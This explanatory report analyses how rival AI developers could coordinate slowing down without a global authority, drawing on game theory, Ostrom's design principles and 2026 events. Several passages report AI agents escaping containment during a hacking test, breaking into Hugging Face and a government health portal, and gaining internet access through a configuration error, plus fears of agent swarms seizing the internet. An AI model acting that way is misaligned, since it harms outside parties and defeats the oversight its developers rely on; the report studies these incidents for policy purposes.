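# How AI developers can coordinate their responses to shared risk without a global governing body

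## What coordination without a governing body involves

Several companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and some of the dangers of those systems extend well beyond the companies that build them. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models among the most capable of their time. They coordinate when they agree on a common response to such a danger and keep to it, even though no global authority can force them to. Researchers, employees and campaign groups press for such agreements, and national governments can help or hinder them.

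On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI models to be improved more slowly. Three rivals publicly agreed the same day: Elon Musk of SpaceXAI an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). They had made no joint decision, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed to be worked out. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

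### Why the risk is shared

A risk is shared when one party's failure harms others, however careful they have been. Business Standard describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) got around their containment, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The damage was small. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. The forecast is his own worry, and he offers no measurements to support it. But the risk would be shared even if the forecast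 were much milder, because the agents had already broken into an outside company's systems. Anthropic reported in the same month that its own models had entered outside systems in three cases.

Developers also share a political risk, because public alarm about one company's agents can lead to rules that bind all of them. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms are set by others.

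Safety is partly what economists call a public good: nobody can be excluded from its benefits, and one party's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose there are five developers, and a precaution costs each developer that adopts it $3 million and saves each of the five $1 million in expected losses. If all five adopt it, each spends $3 million and saves $5 million. If only four adopt it, the fifth saves $4 million and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, adopting the precaution costs a developer $3 million and saves it only $1 million, so each is tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from the safety others pay for without paying for it. These figures also leave out losses to the public. If the public stands to lose another $20 million, no company's accounts would include that loss, so even five developers in perfect agreement might buy too little safety.

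People free-ride less than this arithmetic predicts. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage forests, fisheries and irrigation, reviewed the evidence in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). In experiments where players chose once whether to pay towards a public good, they gave on average 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would have been best for the group. Standard theory predicts that they would give nothing.

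Some safety measures also benefit the developers that adopt them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month's events. Amodei makes a related claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies take an interest in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. Both mechanisms work best on harms that customers or recruits can see, and do little to prevent rare failures that harm third parties.

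### Four things that people confuse

A joint response is an action that several developers agree to take on a risk. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from developers acting alike by coincidence. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen short in safety tests. Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces his post. Each company acted for its own reasons and could have reversed its decision without breaking an agreement with the other.

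Developers need more deliberate contact to exchange information. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, with each side guaranteeing not to keep the other's data. Each would learn about weaknesses it might have missed. The reported terms don't give either company a say in what the other releases.

Contact of this kind may still help. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom noted that simply letting people talk reduces overharvesting of a shared resource, contrary to the predictions of game theory. Companies competing for customers and capital are very different from players in a laboratory, so the result is only a reason to try talking.

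Developers can also make the same promise. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, Altman answered "we will do the same". The two public promises are voluntary, and their wording happens to match. If the companies later interpret "employee-like access" differently, no one has the authority to decide which interpretation is right.

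An organisation that can decide for its members would fill that gap. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the plan is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers. A body with that kind of authority could overrule a member, which matching promises cannot do.

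### Who takes part

The developers hold the models, the computers and most of the knowledge of what has gone wrong. The Associated Press notes in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) that in theory they could slow down at any time. But none of them can slow a rival, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. Their motives are also open to question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a longstanding critic of technology executives' manifestos, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

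AI developers' employees see problems early and can make them known. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. By then, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. But employees do not set the training schedule. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reported that by late November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. Amodei still called a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay.

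Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, can test models, check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report what they find, but only with the company's consent. Fladgate notes that Anthropic decided not to submit one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for pre-release testing by AISI, the British government's testing body, and that AISI could not require it to under the UK's voluntary system. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. He is right that the comparison leaves this out. Evaluators without penalties cannot make a company stop, though they can still usefully give rivals a reason to believe one another.

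Campaign groups and independent researchers do not control any models, but they can gather support, draft proposals and press lawmakers. They often want something different from what the developers offer. The AI Futures Project, a research group, responded to the staff letter with its own tentative proposals for American regulation. Others reject pacing as too weak. When Amodei set out ideas for legislation on 30 November, Representative Greg Casar replied that he and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

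National governments are the only actors on this list that can compel a developer, but their authority largely ends at their borders, and they may choose not to use it. The White House accord that several developers signed on 29 September is voluntary. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### No authority above the developers

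States have not given any international body the power to halt a company's training run or block a release, and the large AI powers have reasons not to. Washington treats leadership in AI as a strategic matter, and Amodei himself wants to slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows. According to the Associated Press, he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement between the United States and its adversaries. He considers testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. The global body is still only a proposal, as is the pact that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for in November, which would require that humans always control AI.

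Developers are still subject to the law. The European Union has its AI Act, and California has AI safety laws, which an expert group is to find ways to strengthen under an order Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September. Competition law also applies and can hinder cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from it. A developer with customers in many countries answers to many authorities, with no single authority above them.

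### Many centres of decision

Political scientists call governance polycentric when many centres of decision each govern part of a problem and none sits above the rest. Ostrom (2010), in an excerpt from *Beyond Markets and States*, traces the idea to her early work on the water industry in California, and to Vincent Ostrom and Charles Tiebout, who formulated it to describe how metropolitan areas govern themselves. Her later work challenged the common belief that people who share a resource will ruin it unless an outside authority imposes rules. Some do, but others write their own rules, watch one another and punish breaches even when doing so leaves them worse off. They keep to burdensome rules as long as they believe that most of the others do too.

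It is puzzling that groups manage to govern themselves at all, because everyone in a group benefits from good rules whether or not they helped write them. Rule-making is therefore a public good, which invites free-riding, and monitoring raises the same problem. Ostrom studied many cases to find specific rules that long-lived institutions had in common, and found none. She did find more general similarities, which she set out as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

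| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | What users may take depends on local conditions and on the work or money they put in. |
| A say in the rules | Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. |
| Monitoring | Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. |
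| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the breach. |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle a dispute quickly, cheaply and close to home. |
| The right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. |
| Nested layers | In large systems, small groups run their own affairs and larger bodies handle what passes between them. |

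*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that tested the principles. Ostrom's chapter reports an earlier count of 33 papers, of which 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and one strongly challenged them. The papers dealt with forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries, so the principles can be applied to AI only by analogy, and three of the principles fit AI badly.

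According to Ostrom, boundaries matter because people who restrain themselves want to know that strangers will not take what they left. Unlike a village that can keep outsiders off its pasture, AI developers cannot keep a newcomer from training a model, and safety advocates worry about smaller systems that anyone can download and alter. It is also unclear what the limit would apply to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as covering AI systems "above a specified capability level" within a jurisdiction, but someone has to set that level. Berkowitz doubted in September that the four leaders meant the same thing by "slow".

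Monitoring is easy where users can see one another at work, but model training happens out of sight, and even a model's developer may have trouble following what its agents do. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. One OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and the prime minister disclosed it only in late September.

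Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom at first, because the initial penalty in many systems is too small to outweigh the gain from cheating. She concluded that the penalty works because the offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else learns that breaches are detected. This leniency is reasonable when a single breach does little harm. If Amodei's fears are sound, one breach in AI could do enormous harm, and the developers currently have no common body to impose even a token penalty. But most of the failures disclosed in 2026 were survivable, and a mild first penalty could have worked in those cases.

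The remaining principles apply more easily. The leading developers are few enough to write rules together, although the public, whom those rules would also affect, has no part in writing them. There is already a dispute over whether the costs are proportionate to the benefits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposed requirements are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot.

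A lasting joint response by developers requires several things, roughly in order. A developer needs a reason to hold back when its rivals may not. Enough people inside and outside the companies must support a shared demand, a step called mobilisation. Someone must then turn that support into a collective decision, a choice made by a known procedure that those it covers accept as settling what they will do. The parties must agree how many of them it binds, how much each must do, and whether one party's promise still holds if another breaks its own. After that, they must share warnings, respond to incidents together, check that promises are kept, and keep the rules in force even when members would rather leave, all within what competition law allows rivals to agree. On 12 September, it took nine hours to gather support from the leaders of four companies, and they had yet to make a collective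 decision.

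## Why a developer hesitates to slow down alone

A developer that slows down alone bears the full burden of doing so, while others share the safety benefit. Whether slowing down is still worthwhile depends partly on what its rivals do, and it has to choose without knowing that. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, helps separate two reasons for hesitating. A developer may gain from racing even if its rivals slow down, or it may be willing to slow down but doubt that they will.

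### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers must each choose between slowing down and racing. Each developer's payoff is a number that sums up everything it cares about in an outcome, including profit and the danger of a disaster. The invented numbers below form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

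| Prisoner's dilemma | Second slows | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer slows, the first gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If the second races, the first gets nothing by slowing and 2 by racing. The second developer faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because a developer that believed it would still race.

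The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. Its payoffs are the same as those above, except that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. A developer therefore does better when both are careful than when it gets ahead of a careful rival.

| Stag hunt | Second slows | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

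Each developer now prefers to slow down if the other does. But if both are racing, neither gains by slowing alone, so they can stay in a race that neither wants. Let *p* be the probability that the other developer slows. Slowing then gives 4*p* on average, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more. A developer that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to slow down still does better on average by racing.

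More rivals make this much harder. Suppose a developer has five, and its restraint is worthwhile only if all of them slow down. If each decides independently, the developer needs *p*⁵ ≥ 2/3, so it must be about 92 per cent confident in each rival. If it is 80 per cent confident in each, the chance that all five slow down is only 33 per cent. Real developers follow the same news and watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and an agreement might raise all five probabilities at once. A response might also work even if some rivals don't slow down.

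Public support for slowing down is weak evidence about these probabilities. In the stag hunt, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival also races. It therefore has a reason to endorse slowing down whether or not it plans to slow down itself, and a rival who understands this will discount the endorsement. Company leaders risked little by making their statements on 12 September, so the statements on their own gave rivals little reason for 92 per cent confidence.

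In a stag hunt, good evidence that others will slow down may be enough to persuade a developer to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs. A philosophy teacher rejects the prisoner's dilemma label in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That division is plausible for companies because a faster training run helps a developer whether or not its rivals hold back, while a costly safety test may be worth adopting only if rivals adopt it too.

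### What makes slowing down less of a gamble

In 2019, three researchers at OpenAI set out the conditions under which AI companies could be expected to cooperate on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote the choice in general form. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both slow, *b* when it slows alone, *c* when it races while the other slows, and *d* when both race. Slowing is the better choice when

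*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Their five factors are the five ways to make this inequality easier to satisfy. The last column of the table gives the confidence a developer in the stag hunt above would need if one payoff changed by one point.

| Factor | In plain words | Change to the stag hunt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to slow | None, since trust is *p* itself | 2/3 |
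| Shared upside | Both gain more if both slow | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing past a careful rival gains less | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | A race is worse for both | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

Even then, a developer with five independent rivals would need 87 per cent confidence that each will slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes slowing down the better choice, but changing the payoffs can turn it into a different game. For example, a 2-point penalty for racing would cut the payoff for overtaking a careful rival from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 each developer gets when both slow down.

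Trust and payoffs affect each other. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. They expect trust to be hardest for close competitors, because each can gain most by overtaking the other. The incentive to race also depends on an advantage to being first, which they admit may be weak or absent in AI because a company that arrives second can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

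### Repeated choices and a decisive finish

Developers make this choice again with each new model, so one that races today may pay for it later. Suppose two developers in a prisoner's dilemma each slow down for as long as the other does, and race in every later round after a breach. Three payoffs matter:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer gets by racing while the other slows.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both slow.
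- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both race.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, and lies between 0 and 1. A developer that keeps slowing gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks the arrangement gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good when

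δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* is 4, *R* is 3 and *P* is 2, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/2. A patient developer with a δ of 0.9 gets 30 by slowing and 22 by cheating. An impatient one with a δ of 0.3 gets about 4.3 by slowing and 4.9 by cheating. The calculation assumes rivals notice a breach within one round. If they take longer, a cheating developer collects *T* several times, and the developers need more patience to cooperate.

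A race with a decisive finish undermines this. The threat of later punishment deters less if there may be no later round, and the temptation to cheat grows if one successful sprint could win the race. If *T* rises from 4 to 10, the required δ is 0.875. A developer that values the next round at 95 per cent of this one, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the race will end first, has an effective δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. That is below the required level, so it will cheat, although it would have cooperated when *T* was 4. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to slow down in it. That removes the reason to slow down in the round before, and so on back to the start.

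Askell and colleagues say that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also note that companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that includes a player who begins safely and then copies its rival's last move. The paper examines over what time scale such copying can still promote safety when players who skip precautions can reach the prize first.

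Whether a developer slows down depends on how dangerous the race is as well as how long it lasts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of AI models playing simulated development races, uses an evolutionary model by Domingos and Han as its benchmark. In that model, unsafe play always wins more in a single round but adds to the risk that the eventual winner suffers a setback. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the most common strategy is to play unsafely in every round. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent, it is to start safely and then copy. Repeated rounds let players reward restraint, but in this model they don't start with restraint until the maximum risk is very high.

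### A model of the race itself

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree and models how much of it competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

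A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety from *s* by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

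The paper also covers cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. When *e* is 1 and μ is 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability raises the danger because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team is then unlikely to win. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

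AI developers are closest to the last row of the table, because they advertise what their models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra, then unreleased, had scored perfectly on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. Askell and colleagues want companies to be open so that rivals will trust them, but they mean openness about intentions and actions, such as how much a company spends on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the harm comes from knowledge about capability. Developers could in principle let rivals confirm their precautions without showing how far ahead they are, though an outsider who inspects a training run is likely to learn about both.

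The percentages come from a simple model and are not forecasts. The model describes a race with one finish line, one winner and equal hostility between all teams, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any developer had won such a race, so the model leaves out the kind of accident that has so far done most to make developers slow down.

### When pausing becomes worthwhile

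The model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't allow a disaster to be worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work.

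In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. Four quantities affect the choice: the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning (*W*, from 0 to 1), uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology (σ), and the harm from losing control of it (*C*). *C* is relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

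Each state has one threshold of *C* above which it will pause if the other does, and another above which it will pause even if the other races. This produces four regimes:

| Regime | How the states behave |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe. |
| Trust | Each would pause if it were confident that the other would, as in the stag hunt. |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other. |
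| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it. |

For two equally capable states, the thresholds are

*C*₁ = (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*))/2 − 1, for pausing together, and

*C*₂ = (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1)/2 − 1, for pausing regardless.

Here *s* is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85, *e* is about 2.718, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measures how much cutting corners improves the odds of winning. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), *C*₁ is about 1.6 and *C*₂ about 8.9. The states race when a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they need to trust each other to pause, and above 8.9 they pause even without trust.

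A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning less. If σ rises to 0.2 while the winner still takes everything, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

A lead can prevent cooperation that would be possible between equals. In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty and a *C* of 2, equal states are in the Trust regime. If one gains a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, it will pause even if its rival races, because its threshold for doing so falls to about 1.4. But the state behind will now pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, so it races to take advantage of the leader's pause.

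Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows that people worry more, but not how governments weigh catastrophe against victory, which is what *C* measures. Roussel and colleagues also concede that competition still dominates relations between the great powers.

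Applying the model to companies also makes pausing look harder. A government might count the deaths of its citizens as part of *C*, but a company's financial losses stop at bankruptcy. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes that cost more than it can pay. The same risk could therefore put two states in the Trust regime while two profit-seeking companies remained in Preemption. Executives who personally fear a catastrophe might still choose differently. There are also more than two leading developers, which Roussel and colleagues expect would leave less room for a pause.

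### The pauses of 2026

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without waiting for the other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe these first pauses. Much of the stopped work involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

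| Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of its unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
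| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

The two companies acted independently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said on 14 August that it needed no pause on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. In April, before any of the July incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

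The pauses refute the crudest version of the dilemma, in which a developer never slows down unless its rivals do. They are weaker evidence against the dilemma as a whole, because both companies had reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI's own network needed repair. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A developer that slows down to fix its security and keep its staff is acting in its own interest, even if everyone else benefits too.

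The pauses were also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the Anthropic announcement, notes that neither company stopped completely. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about the same time, and OpenAI was about to release Astra. The commentary suggests that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before, which would explain how a company could pause training without an immediate gap in its products.

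OpenAI said that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. It published no total cost, and a company has an interest in making its sacrifices sound large. But permanently using that much computing power for monitoring could matter more than losing two weeks, particularly if a rival uses less.

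A developer can have reason to pause alone and still resume sooner than would be best for everyone. Suppose that each week of a pause costs a company $20 million in lost ground. The first week prevents $50 million of expected damage to the company, and each further week prevents half as much as the one before. The company stops after two weeks, because the second saves it $25 million but the third would save it only $12.5 million. Now suppose that each week also prevents four times as much damage to other people. The third and fourth weeks would then prevent $62.5 million and $31.25 million of damage in total, but a fifth would prevent less than the $20 million it costs, so the pause should last four weeks. Rivals and the public therefore have reason to want two more weeks than the company would choose without an agreement.

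A developer would provide evidence against this longer form of the dilemma if it held back well after fixing its own problems, while a rival visibly gained on it. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay to pretraining came somewhat closer to this because they involved a larger sacrifice than pausing selected tasks, but each company was again responding to weaknesses in its own safety or security. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has resumed because it has solved its problems or because it is losing ground. When OpenAI restarted training in October, it said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found in an earlier review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

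Freedman thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg disagree about market pressure.

### Whether the market already rewards safety

Zuckerberg rejects the idea that developers need to slow down together. In a post quoted in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that each company is responsible for training its models at a safe pace, has good reason to do so and can act on its own. His two main reasons were that users won't want AI agents that disregard their instructions and that companies face significant liability if their systems cause harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026)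 reports that he also predicted trust and alignment would come to distinguish competing models. If so, competition would reward careful developers, and the payoffs would resemble neither of the two games above.

Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse, whose release the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. He does support independent evaluators, one of the proposals in Amodei's essay. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chip company, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Ten days after the original post, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he had again said companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand pushed them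 to be safe.

The August pauses support part of Zuckerberg's argument, because two companies found problems and stopped some of their work without any agreement requiring it. But his argument is about pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Two weeks before his post, Anthropic had distinguished this from pacing across the field, which means having processes that stop competition from weakening safety. Anthropic said this second kind would require coordination between government and industry. A company that can slow down on its own may still not slow down enough when a rival is close behind.

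Askell and colleagues accepted in 2019 that markets reward safe products when buyers can judge their safety, but expected AI buyers to know little about the risks of complex models. Developers themselves may not know much more, so even one with every incentive to be safe can take risks it hasn't noticed. During its April freeze, Anthropic found that over 10 per cent of the training tasks in use had problems, and that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings.

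The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. A test inside OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, so customers choosing between finished products could not have rewarded the safer company beforehand. Liability is meant to cover such cases, and Zuckerberg is right that it gives companies a reason to be careful. But courts act after the damage, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. Askell and colleagues argue that other industries with a strong incentive to move quickly, such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure together keep safety from falling too low. They thought all three were weaker in AI.

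Zuckerberg's own proposal has the same difficulty. He wants developers to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and says Meta has committed to this and others can too. If self-improving AI gave its owner a large lead, a company that kept this commitment alone would slow down while its rivals raced. The Muse delay doesn't test that case, because Meta held back one product for a few months and could release it afterwards.

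## How open letters and staff statements build support

Developers in a stag hunt can keep racing even when none of them wants to, because each doubts that the others will stop. Their employees can get stuck in the same way. An engineer who thinks training should slow down may say nothing because her colleagues seem content, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. Open letters are an easy way to break this silence. Between 2023 and 2026, letters demanding that AI be slowed or restrained gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but none has yet led the developers to slow down together.

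### From private worry to common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 80 per cent of a company's researchers privately want a slower pace. If the company sent each of them that figure in confidence, none would know whether the others had seen it, and a researcher who spoke up might still expect to stand alone. If the company put the figure on its front page, that doubt would disappear, because everyone could see that everyone else had seen it. A public list of names also shows readers which colleagues were willing to be identified.

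Some organisers pursue this effect deliberately. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 about human extinction, came with a note saying it was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped for coordination too. In a comment that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that it becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

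Klingner hopes for more than a letter can establish. A signature from a rival's chief scientist shows that he is worried, but he can still keep racing, for the same competitive reasons that led him to sign.

### How one person can stop a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why people with nearly the same opinions can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits strikes and petitions.

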